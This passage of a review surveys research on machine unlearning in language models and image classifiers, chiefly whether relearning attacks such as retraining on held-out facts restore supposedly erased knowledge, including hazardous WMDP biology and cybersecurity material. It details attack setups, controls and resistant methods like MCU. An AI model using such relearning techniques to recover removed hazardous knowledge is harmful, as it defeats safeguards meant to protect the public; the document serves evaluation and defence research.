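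Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. They used four datasets, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V:

- *Years* asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
- MMLU is a broad benchmark of exam-style questions. They sorted its subjects into ten categories and used four for T, one for V and the other five as the retain set.
- *WMDP-Deduped* is a reduced version of the weapons-related benchmark WMDP.
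- *Random Birthdays* pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth. No model could know these, so they taught them to the model by fine-tuning before they unlearned them.

They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. *Gradient difference* minimises −L_forget + αL_retain, which raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. The weight of the retain set is α. *Random incorrect answer* trains the model on a false statement for each wrong option. The main results come from runs in which accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

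The unlearning data were plain sentences, but the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. RTT therefore also gives the model practice with the answer format. To allow for this, Deeb and Roger gave the original model the same retraining and compared the two:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT)

### Two controls with random birthdays

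The test assumes that learning T doesn't teach V. Deeb and Roger checked this for the birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. That is 49 of 157 questions, about ten more than guessing would get on average. Since this was the highest score they could get, some of the difference is probably luck. Any unlearned model that scores far above 31% on these questions must be using something left over from its earlier training on them.

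They also tested whether RTT could recover facts that were definitely still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The first half still held whatever it had learned, so any loss of accuracy had to come from changes to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%.

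This was meant to be a hard case. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so the model had to suppress some people's birthdays while keeping other people's, and a general tendency to get birthdays wrong would not have been enough. But accuracy on the retained birthdays was only 82% after unlearning. If it also started near 98%, part of the suppression spread to all birthdays, and training on any of them would easily undo that part.

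### What came back

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, RTT recovered most of the accuracy on *Years*. They concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

The recovery rate makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose the original model scores 68% after RTT. An unlearned model that only guesses would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 37%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of about 60%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original model, so most of the lost accuracy has still returned.

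The birthdays gave a different result. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate below 35% is close to what the never-taught model would have scored. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stored the birthdays only superficially, in the way Jain and colleagues describe, which would make them easier to erase. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more robust than it would be on pretrained facts.

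The only dataset with a never-taught control is also the one on which two of the three methods appear to have worked. The study's best evidence for restoration is the high recovery of birthdays after RMU, because the control there rules out learning from T. The 88% figure comes from datasets without that control.

The low recovery of birthdays may also depend on details of the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different years, and RTT recovered the information. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, RTT no longer recovered information unlearned with gradient difference or random incorrect answer. The duplicates could hardly have supplied the missing years, since they were few and gave conflicting years. They seem more likely to have changed how the model stored or unlearned the birthdays, but the study doesn't establish this.

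In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on all four datasets. In their Llama experiments, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the birthdays from 99.3% to 23.5%, and RTT raised it to 87.2%. Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain term, so this result is hard to reconcile with a recovery rate below 35%. The missing retain term, other training settings or the older set of names could explain the difference. Guo and colleagues also ran gradient difference, but accuracy was still 64.9% before any retraining, so that run can't resolve the discrepancy.

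Their other results show why the original model needs the same retraining for comparison. After RTT, three unlearned Llama models scored about 68% on *Years*, while the original model scored 63.2% without it. Restoration alone can't take a model above its original score. The gain of about five points could be chance on a test of this size, but practice with the format or inference from other facts would also raise the score.

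### How independent the facts are

| Dataset | Reason to treat the facts as independent | Never-taught control |
|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | A random generator produced the names and years | At most 31.2% on V |
| Years | Most dates do not determine other dates | None |
| MMLU | T and V come from different subject categories | None |
| WMDP-Deduped | Filtering removed skill-based and similar questions | None |

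For the last three datasets, the assumption rests on how Deeb and Roger selected the questions. To test it directly, they would have needed a model pretrained without the relevant facts.

The assumption is fairly safe for *Years*. One question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. General knowledge of the period would not be enough to choose between these, but a model that had lost the date could still work it out if it remembered that Juan Carlos succeeded Francisco Franco and that Franco died in November 1975. There is no similarly obvious way to infer the release year of the arcade game Pac-Man, which is also in the dataset. A model could probably infer some of the dates from related facts, but it seems unlikely that it could infer most of them.

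MMLU is less convincing. Taking T and V from different categories keeps the retraining from teaching the model much about the test questions, but the model still has everything else it learned in pretraining. One question is about the resistance in the moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter, an instrument that measures electrical power. The options are "low", "very low", "high" and "almost zero", and the right answer is "high". A model that understood electrical circuits could derive this, and one that didn't might choose it because the other three options are similar.

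Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP strictly. They started with 3,260 questions about biology and cybersecurity, removed those that tested a skill, and then removed any that an embedding model (which turns text into vectors that can be compared) rated as too similar to another. This left 785 questions. They also read pairs just below the similarity limit to check that the questions weren't about the same fact.

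However, this kind of filter finds questions that resemble each other, while an inference can combine facts that don't, as in the invented families of Wu and colleagues. The filter also compares the questions only with one another, so it can't detect when an answer follows from ordinary computing or biology knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. Even facts about different invented people are not automatically independent, since Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions about some invented people improved answers about others.

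The missing control affects the size of the result more than its direction. Take again an unlearned model that scores 60% after RTT and an original that scores 68%. If a never-taught model would score 40% after the same retraining, residue must account for 20 of the 28 points between it and the original, or 71%. If it would score 55%, residue must account for only 5 of 13 points, or 38%. A never-taught score of 55% seems unlikely for *Years*, because the answer options are so close together. These experiments don't give the never-taught score for MMLU and WMDP, where it could be substantial.

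### Why training on some facts brings back others

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that ordinary unlearning damages general machinery that many facts rely on. A model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because it has lost that fact or because its general concept of a capital has been damaged. When they unlearned this sentence, the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain weakened 84% as much as the Paris fact, by their measure. Retraining on any fact that uses the same machinery would repair that machinery.

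Sondej and Yang tested this with 50 unlearning runs on WMDP questions, each followed by the same attack on held-out facts. They recorded each model's accuracy when its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. The attack never raised accuracy above this level, so it reversed only the unlearning that had come with wider damage. The 0.1% limit is partly fitted to these runs, because they found it by trial and error.

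They use this to explain the near-total recovery that Deeb and Roger saw, because the limit in that study was 5%. The two limits aren't directly comparable, since one is on accuracy and the other is on loss. But the explanation fits the observation that stronger and more damaging unlearning didn't prevent recovery. The older methods also needed some damage to work at all. When Sondej and Yang limited the damage to 0.1%, none of these methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

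This account is compatible with both restoration and reconstruction. For a question about biology, repairing the model's general machinery might restore access to a stored answer, or it might restore general knowledge from which the model can derive one. A random birth year can't be derived from general knowledge, so it must have survived in the weights.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the common damage geometrically. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most across a set of texts. Most of the variation lay in a few dominant directions, which many texts have in common. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. In a simplified model of training, the fraction R_k that retraining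 reverses along direction k is

R_k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²n)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only about 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed *Minor Component Unlearning* (MCU), which concentrates the changes in the low-variance directions. They combined it with Sondej and Yang's method, which filters common directions out of each unlearning step, and ran RTT on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy on forgotten facts.

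| Dataset | Original model | After RMU | After RMU and RTT | After MCU combination | After MCU combination and RTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| WMDP-Bio | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The RMU results largely replicate the earlier finding, although recovery on the biology questions was less complete. RMU also did much more general damage, lowering the MMLU score from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 56.8%, while the MCU combination kept it at 63.8% or higher.

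The MCU results on *Years* partly make up for the lack of a never-taught control. After retraining on the same 80% of the dates, the model unlearned with MCU reached only 30.9% on the rest, compared with 64.3% for the model unlearned with RMU. Training on 80% of the dates therefore doesn't by itself teach a model the others. The MCU model is not a true never-taught control, because its unlearning may have blocked inferences that an untouched model could make, but its result makes it harder to attribute the RMU model's score to the retraining data.

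Forgotten facts can return even without retraining on any of them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it only on new people, whose answers came from the same range as B's. Recall of A collapsed early in the fine-tuning, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about A, so the model could not have relearned them from that data.

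They explain the collapse with a smaller network in which a vector represents the subject of each fact:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

μ is the same for every subject, e_i is specific to one subject, and α sets how much the subjects have in common. Because all subjects share μ, training on new facts also moves the internal states of the old facts. To a good approximation, every old state moves in the same direction at the same rate, −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The network now favours the wrong range of answers, but the differences between the old states, which identify their answers, remain.

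Once the network has learned the new facts individually, a large common shift begins to interfere with them too. The network rescales each state to a fixed size, so the shift shrinks the part specific to each fact. Further training then reduces the shift, and the facts about A become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed the shift directly, recall of A returned almost completely. The slow decline at the end came from changes specific to each fact, which accumulated and did not reverse.

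This experiment was about ordinary forgetting, and an unlearning method may act differently. But the experiment shows in detail how a network can lose access to many facts at once while still storing each of them, and how training on different facts can restore access.

### When the facts do not return

A fact that stays lost after RTT may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a separate part of the network. Training on T would reveal the facts in T but leave the facts in V hidden. They tried RTT on a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wide search over training settings, RTT brought accuracy to the level reached by fine-tuning the original model. But RepNoise doesn't hide facts one at a time, so this result doesn't rule out the case they describe.

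The same doubt applies to MCU. Its designers say the ideal is zero mutual information, but their formula predicts slow recovery along low-variance directions whether or not the original information remains. They also argue that retraining on a batch of facts can't reliably reconstruct these directions, because the effects of different facts average out. If so, RTT would fail against a method that only displaced each fact separately. MCU's score of 30.9% on *Years* therefore shows that it resists this attack, but not whether the dates are gone.

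A model can also fail to recover because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three versions of Llama-3.1-8B damaged in this way regained at most 1.2 percentage points after a relearning attack. They performed too poorly on everything for the attack to reveal much about particular facts. In another case, a collapsed model's score rose because relearning partly repaired the model, not because the targeted knowledge had returned. Low recovery is therefore informative only if the model still works well on other material.

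A direct check would be to take a model known to contain certain facts, deliberately hide each one separately, and see whether RTT finds them. The stress test with frozen layers came close, but it probably also suppressed the retained birthdays.

This method works for facts because they can be arbitrary, but it does not help with skills, which are useful because they carry over to cases that nobody has taught. Deeb and Roger point out that the ability to write code is hard to divide into independent parts, because practice on one program helps with the next. When they filtered WMDP, they removed questions such as which inputs would make a given piece of code return a particular number. A model that regained this ability after training on half of the questions might have recovered an old skill or learned a new one from the examples.

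## When the relearning data teach the test

Relearning data can raise a test score by supplying some of the answers or by giving the model practice with the question format. Experimenters can reduce the first risk, and apparently rule out reconstruction, by making the model forget facts about invented people.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues. It has 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each, written by a language model. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then make it unlearn ten of them. If the starting model predates TOFU, everything the fine-tuned model knows about the ten must come from the fine-tuning. Making a reference model also takes little compute, because researchers only have to fine-tune the same starting model on the other 190 authors.

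Invented people seem to leave no room for inference, either from facts about real writers or from facts about one another.

### Gains with nothing to restore

Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on Phi-1.5, a small language model that was released before TOFU and so had not been trained on its biographies. They generated ten multiple-choice questions about each author, 2,000 in total, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Fine-tuning significantly improved its accuracy on the held-out questions, even though there was no knowledge of the biographies to restore.

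The paper describes the questions as being about different people. The result depends on this because there are ten questions per author. A random draw of 500 fine-tuning questions would have included at least one about each of about 94% of the authors, and training on a question about an author's genre could help the model answer one about her books.

Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in TOFU but don't identify them. One likely correlation is between names and birthplaces. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti comes from Kuwait City, Ji-Hoon Kim from Seoul and Ingrid Christensen from Copenhagen, so a model that has learned where names are common can often guess the birthplace. Another is between an author's subject and book titles. Hina Ameen, who writes about geology, wrote *Granite Glossary* and *Shale Stories*. A language model prompted to invent 200 authors will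 make many of them typical, and typical facts are easy to guess. There are exceptions, such as Moshe Ben-David, who was born in Tel Aviv and writes about Islam.

Phi-1.5 presumably knew before the fine-tuning that Kim is a Korean surname. The fine-tuning could have taught it to use such clues on this test, to answer with a letter, and perhaps to exploit some habit of the question writer, such as making the right option longer than the others. Feng and colleagues conclude that training on retained data may introduce knowledge about the forget set. The experiment supports the weaker claim that such training can make a model better at answering questions about the forget set. But this is enough to distort a relearning study, because an unlearned model would get the same help whether or not it had kept any knowledge of that set.

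They therefore propose *minimal information injection*, the principle that a test of unlearning should add as little new information to the model as possible. They also recommend setting an "injection budget" for how much an attack may add. They suggest measuring this roughly, either by counting the bits available to the attacker or by testing how much the relearning data improve answers that they shouldn't affect. If researchers apply the second measure to a model that has nothing to restore, it becomes a comparison with a reference model.

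### Titles and passages that returned

Hu, Fu and colleagues (*Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, 2025) also used TOFU and Phi-1.5, but they required written answers, which are much harder to guess. They fine-tuned the model on TOFU and used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten authors. They then retrained it on questions and answers that named only one book by each author, and asked it to name their other books.

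One question was to name a book by Al-Kuwaiti other than *Promise by the Seine*. The original model answered *Le Petit Sultan*, and the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law". After 15 steps of relearning the answer was "Chenabao Boyoungou", after 30 it was *Le Petit Sultan*, and after 48 it was "Promise by the River Algiers", which looks like an imitation of the title in the relearning data. Too much relearning can therefore hide a fact that a shorter run would have revealed.

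As a control, Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary copy of Phi-1.5 on the relearning data alone. The table shows how often each model produced a missing title.

| Steps of training on the relearning data | 15 | 30 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Phi-1.5 with no other TOFU training | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

There were only ten authors, so 40% presumably means four of them. But a model would be very unlikely to produce *Le Petit Sultan* by chance, so even one exact title is good evidence that the title had survived. Near misses are harder to interpret. For the author of *The Matrimony Plan*, the relearned model gave "The Whispering Heart" instead of *The Whisper of Hearts*. Hu and colleagues didn't count this as a success, and a model might well suggest such a title for any romantic novelist.

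This control had not learned about the other 190 authors, so it knew less about what TOFU's book titles are like than a true reference model would. A second experiment avoids most of this problem by using text that nobody could infer. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 model memorise paragraphs from a Harry Potter novel, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on general facts about the three main characters. They then gave it the first half of each of 15 passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the book, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 0.78 after relearning. A Llama-2 model that had not memorised the paragraphs scored 0.14 both before and after training on the same facts. Facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione don't determine the next forty words of a novel, so almost all of the recovery must be restoration.

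### Shared topic or shared wording

Researchers disagree about why harmless data like these bring forgotten material back. Hu and colleagues emphasise how closely the data are related to the forgotten material. They took a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, retrained it on several kinds of text, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Its accuracy was 24.7% without relearning and 25.1% after training on gibberish. Training on general knowledge about some of the questions' topics raised it to 47.8% in English and 43.8% in German. The *BLUR* benchmark likewise reported stronger recovery from more closely related data.

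*Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that the topic of the relearning text matters much less than its sentence form. It points out that *BLUR* trained on each text for a fixed number of epochs, so longer texts got more training steps. *BLUR* also measured recovery only at the end of training, although recovery can peak earlier. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gave every text the same number of steps and reported each run's best score, related texts lost most of their advantage. On the Harry Potter questions, filler text did about as well as paragraphs about Harry Potter.

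This correction has its own weaknesses. Reporting the best score favours runs whose scores fluctuate a lot. The score also measured how closely an answer resembled the original model's answer, so a text could raise it partly by getting the model to write normal sentences again.

The paper's own experiment on TOFU is better evidence. The researchers made a version of Llama-2 forget ten authors, then asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. They compared two kinds of relearning data:

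- Other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born or what they wrote.
- Questions asking for the full names of retained authors, in nearly the same words as the test.

They measured how similar two strings are in wording with

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other, and |s| is the length of a string. The name questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test, and the questions about the forgotten authors had 0.23.

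The name questions restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the forgotten authors did, after all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while the name questions brought names back within a few steps. After SCRUB, another of the methods, the name questions could restore the names completely. The researchers also gave both kinds of data to a reference model that had learned only about the 190 retained authors. It produced none of the forgotten names at any check up to step 47, so the whole gain from the name questions counted as excess recovery.

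Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase that starts the answer, "The full name of the author is", and suppressed the name itself less. Training on other authors made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the name. To check this, they divided the model's loss on the stock words by its loss on the name, and found that the ratio rose during unlearning. When they paraphrased the questions before unlearning, so that the model couldn't just suppress one phrase, the ratio settled near 1 and the names became much harder to bring back. As with MCU, the names may have been better hidden rather than gone.

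One of the two sets of relearning data contains at least one answer to the test, although the researchers take the reference model's score of zero to show that neither set does. The questions about forgotten authors include one that asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, with the answer Kuwait City, and the test asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a particular date. The reference model still failed to give the name, perhaps because language models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. Its score shows that it couldn't use the relearning data to answer in this form, but not that the data contained nothing useful. The main result is unaffected, because the name questions never mention the forgotten authors.

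Both sides of the dispute may be right about the material they tested. Wording should matter most when the forget set is repetitive, as TOFU's name questions are. It can't be the only factor, since the German text shared little wording with an English test and worked almost as well as the English text. The attempt to explain *BLUR*'s results by wording is less convincing than the TOFU experiment, because filler text was almost as similar to the test questions (about 0.18) as the most closely related texts were (0.19 to 0.23).

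Neither explanation by itself favours restoration or reconstruction. The TOFU result supports restoration because the reference model regained nothing from the same data.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

The format of the test probably explains why an untaught model improved on questions about invented authors while a reference model regained nothing. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so with four options, a clue that rules out two wrong ones raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. If the model has to write the name itself, and the same clue halves a list of 100,000 plausible names, its chance rises only from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. On a test of ten authors, both would show up as 0%.

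The reference model might therefore have improved too if the researchers had given it multiple-choice questions. A model can answer these correctly without knowing the facts, while a test that requires the exact name can miss partial knowledge. Researchers can use either format, but they have to use the same one for the unlearned model and the reference model.

An unlearned model can also recover in one format but not in another. Hu and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B in both formats after RMU and relearning, and GPT-4 scored the written answers from 1 to 10.

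| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Score for written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.89 |
| After RMU and relearning | 48.1% | 2.24 |

The model regained about four-fifths of its lost accuracy on multiple choice but less than a tenth of its lost score for written answers, most of which just repeated the same token. RMU corrupts one chosen layer of the network, and damage to that layer caused much of the failure to write answers, so the failure doesn't show that the knowledge was gone. When Hu and colleagues reset the layer before relearning, the written score rose to 4.84, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%.

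The format of the relearning data also matters. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from ordinary documents, then retrained each on both kinds of material. The models tended to need fewer samples to relearn when the format matched the one used for unlearning. This fits the idea that unlearning partly suppresses a way of answering, and that practice in the same format restores it. Feng and colleagues recommend testing each model in several formats, because a model that can state a supposedly unlearned fact in any of them still has that knowledge.

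### Forgotten, retained and unrelated data

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared three sources of relearning data. They used gradient ascent to make the language model Yi-6B unlearn real scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained it on different amounts of forgotten, retained or unrelated data. The table gives its accuracy on the forgotten material after each run.

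| Amount of relearning data, relative to the forget set | Forgotten data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A tenth of the forgotten data can directly teach the model only about a tenth of what it lost, so it can't have supplied most of the 67.3%. The same amount of retained data had almost no effect, so general training on text doesn't explain the increase either. As in RTT, training on some of the forgotten texts probably reversed the suppression of all of them.

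The 65.7% from unrelated data is weaker evidence of restoration than it looks, because unlearning had damaged the whole model. In a run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the score on a set of arithmetic word problems fell from 39.6% to zero. Training on unrelated text can repair a model's general ability to handle language, and a working model can predict much of a scientific abstract it has never seen. Testing a reference model would show how much of the 65.7% any working model could reach, which might be most of it.

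In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used a more selective method, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forgotten material. Accuracy on that material fell to 27.8%, while accuracy on retained material stayed at 51.4%. Retraining on unrelated data then raised accuracy on the forgotten material only to 31.5%. This result fits this explanation, because the model had less general damage for unrelated text to repair.

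After some milder unlearning runs, training on the whole forget set raised accuracy on that set to as much as 83.8%, above the original 78.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have helped the model reorganise its features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained again on the test material.

### How much the relearning data could have supplied

Another way to check whether the relearning data supplied the answers is to count bits. If the recovered answers contain more information than the relearning data could have supplied, the rest must have come from somewhere else. Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the recovered answers by multiplying the number of questions by the bits needed to specify one answer and by the share of answers that are correct. This overestimates the information because it includes answers the model would have guessed correctly.

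A stricter estimate uses the same reasoning as Fano's inequality. If N questions each have k equally likely options, a model that answers a share p of them correctly needs at least

N [log₂ k − H(p) − (1 − p) log₂(k − 1)] bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The result is zero when p is 1/k, as it should be for pure guessing. For Zephyr-7B's score of 62.4% after five harmless samples (N ≈ 1,300, k = 4), the simple estimate is about 1,620 bits, and the stricter one is about 580.

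Five samples could easily contain 580 bits. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character, so 600 characters would be enough. The bound is therefore very loose if it counts everything in the relearning data. Nearly all of that information is irrelevant to the test, and a passage written without the questions in mind will contain few of the answers. The relevant quantity is how much someone with the model's other knowledge could learn about the answers from the data, and nobody can calculate that for ordinary text.

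The estimate of how much information the model needs is also unreliable, because it assumes that every option is equally likely. A rule such as "choose the longest option" takes only a few bits to learn. If the question writer tended to make right answers longer, as can happen in biology tests, this rule could add many correct answers. Experimenters can also add information by choosing the best result after seeing the test scores. This effect is small, since picking the best of 30 checkpoints adds at most log₂ 30, or about 5 bits.

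Even a large gap between the two quantities would show only that the recovered answers did not come from new content. The model could still have worked them out from knowledge it was supposed to keep. The argument can therefore separate restoration from reconstruction only when the answers are impossible to guess, like the random birthdays, or nearly impossible, like the names of TOFU's authors.

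## Image classifiers compared with models retrained from scratch

With a small image classifier, researchers can check how many of the forgotten pictures a reference model labels correctly, whereas in text experiments they usually have to argue that a model could not have guessed the missing fact.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, chose image classifiers partly because this let them list exactly which 500 pictures the model should forget. A developer who wants a language model to forget how to make bioweapons but still know biology can't draw a clear line between the two or identify every document that taught the model something dangerous. Scoring was also simple, because a classifier either picks the right class or doesn't. The original network took only about three hours to train on one graphics card, so they could also train a reference model. A typical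 unlearning run took two and a half hours.

### Five hundred unusual airplanes

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. These are small photographs in ten equal classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. The researchers then made the network unlearn 500 of the 5,000 airplane images. Their reference model started from the same random weights but trained only on the other 49,500 images.

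They tried about a dozen unlearning methods. SCRUB trains the network to match the original network's outputs on retained images and to differ from them on forgotten ones. Random Relabeling gives every forgotten image a new random label at each step. Circuit Breakers, which other researchers designed for language models, pushes the network's internal activations on forgotten images away from their original values.

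After unlearning with these three methods, accuracy on the forgotten airplanes was around 50%. The reference model scored slightly below 50%, so at this point the unlearning appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the networks for ten more epochs on retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100% in the three unlearned networks but hardly changed in the reference model. The excess recovery was about 50 points, or roughly 250 of the 500 airplanes. The reference model had the same extra training, so the unlearned networks must have kept something from their original training on these airplanes.

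In the airplane experiment, "airplane" is the right answer for every forgotten picture, so a network could raise its score just by giving that answer more often when a picture is hard to recognise. Siddiqui and colleagues avoided this problem in another version, which used 500 forgotten pictures from all ten classes. The reference model's accuracy was very low both before and after the extra training, while many of the unlearned networks again reached nearly 100%. This is better evidence of restoration, since no single answer would be right for all the pictures.

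They trained only one network per method in each setting, but a gap of 50 points is far too large to be explained by variation between training runs. They found similar gaps with a network almost twice the size and with CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 classes, where the forgotten pictures were apples. TAR, a method designed to make language models resist this kind of retraining, added no protection.

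### Typical pictures come back whether or not anything survived

These results depend on which 500 pictures the network had to forget. Siddiqui and colleagues deliberately chose unusual ones, using a *consistency score* that Ziheng Jiang and colleagues had already computed for every picture in the collection. To score a picture, Jiang and colleagues trained many networks on random samples of the data that left it out, and counted how often these networks still gave the right label:

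C(x, y) = E_D [ P( f_D(x) = y ) ]

Here x is the picture, y is its label, D is a random sample of the training data that excludes x, and f_D is a network trained on D. The full score also averages over samples of different sizes. A score of 0.95 means that 95% of the networks label the picture correctly without having been trained on it. Pictures with high scores are called *typical*, and those with low scores *atypical*.

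Typicality therefore directly measures how far a network can reconstruct an item. Each network behind the score is a reference model for the pictures it wasn't trained on. An ordinary side view of an airliner against a blue sky has a high score because a network can learn to label it from thousands of other pictures. A blurred close-up of a tail fin probably has a low score. So does a picture with a wrong label, because training on the other pictures makes the recorded label less likely. A network that gives the recorded label for such a picture has almost certainly memorised it.

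When the forget set consisted of typical airplanes, the reference model classified them essentially perfectly before any relearning, and all the unlearned networks did so after relearning. The unlearned networks may well have kept traces of these pictures, but their recovery isn't evidence of it, because a network without any traces would have scored the same.

Recovery after Random Relabeling can be misleading. The method made the network misclassify all the typical airplanes, although a reference network that had never seen them would have recognised nearly all of them. Relearning then brought its accuracy back to 100%. Subtracting the reference network's gain would give Random Relabeling a very large excess recovery because its starting score was so much lower, even though the two networks ended up equal.

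A random selection of 500 airplanes gave almost the same result as the typical ones, because most pictures are typical. This is a problem for relearning tests in general, because an experimenter who picks the forget set at random will mostly test items the model can infer from what it retains. A full recovery will then look impressive even if nothing survived. Fazel and colleagues, who used a random 10% of a knowledge graph, had a milder version of this problem because their reference model could already predict many of the deleted facts.

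Even atypical pictures can be guessed to some extent. The reference model still recognised almost half of the unusual airplanes, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. In this respect the pictures are less suitable than Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, which a model that had never been taught them could hardly predict at all. But someone has measured how guessable each picture is, which is an advantage.

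### What the relearning data contributed

In other runs, Siddiqui and colleagues put some of the forgotten pictures back into the relearning data and tested the networks on the rest. When all the forgotten pictures were airplanes, the reference model improved slightly as the number of returned pictures rose from zero to 10 and then to 100. This was new learning, because the model had not been trained on any of the 500 forgotten pictures before relearning. Unusual airplanes may share visual features, or the model may have become more likely to label any strange picture an airplane. An unlearned network would benefit in the same way, so part of its recovery in these runs is new learning rather than restoration.

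When the pictures came from all ten classes, the reference model did not improve. Learning that one odd picture shows a frog doesn't help a network recognise an unrelated odd picture of a truck. So the unlearned networks' recovery can't be due to what the returned pictures taught them about the others.

Siddiqui and colleagues say that this follows from the definition of atypicality, but the small improvement with airplanes shows that a low score doesn't guarantee it. The networks used to compute the scores had usually trained on some of the other unusual airplanes, whereas the reference model had trained on none of the 500. Returning 100 of them may have helped the model recognize the others. Typicality measures what a network can infer from the particular data retained, so removing many related items at once can change it.

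They also tested whether the relearning images had to be familiar. They retrained a network unlearned with SCRUB on CIFAR-10's test images, which it had never trained on, instead of the retained training images. The network relearned the forgotten images somewhat less well, especially when the relearning data included few or none of them. If relearning only made the network better at recognising each class in general, new images should have been at least as useful as familiar ones. The advantage of familiar images suggests that retraining on them moves the weights back towards the values they had when the network could label both these images and the forgotten ones.

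However, CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, about a fifth as many as the retain set. Training on the unseen images therefore involved less variety and, over the same number of epochs, fewer steps, which could explain some of the difference. Unfamiliar data can also repair the damage from unlearning. In the knowledge graphs of Fazel and colleagues, updates with only new facts still produced most of the usual leakage.

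The repair explanation fits two other observations. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned the original network on retained images without any added pressure to change its weights, it didn't forget the 500 pictures. After unlearning, the same kind of training can make the network's memories of them usable again. Networks whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to resist relearning better, although the most resistant ones were the least accurate on ordinary test images.

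### Generators that forgot a whole category

When a network forgets a whole category, rather than 500 pictures out of 5,000, no examples of that category remain in the retain set. Mandal and Gottwald studied this case with networks that generate images. They made one network forget the digit 1 from MNIST and another forget male faces from CelebA, then trained each on 20 of the forgotten pictures for 50 steps. They gave the same training to reference models that had trained only on the other digits or only on female faces.

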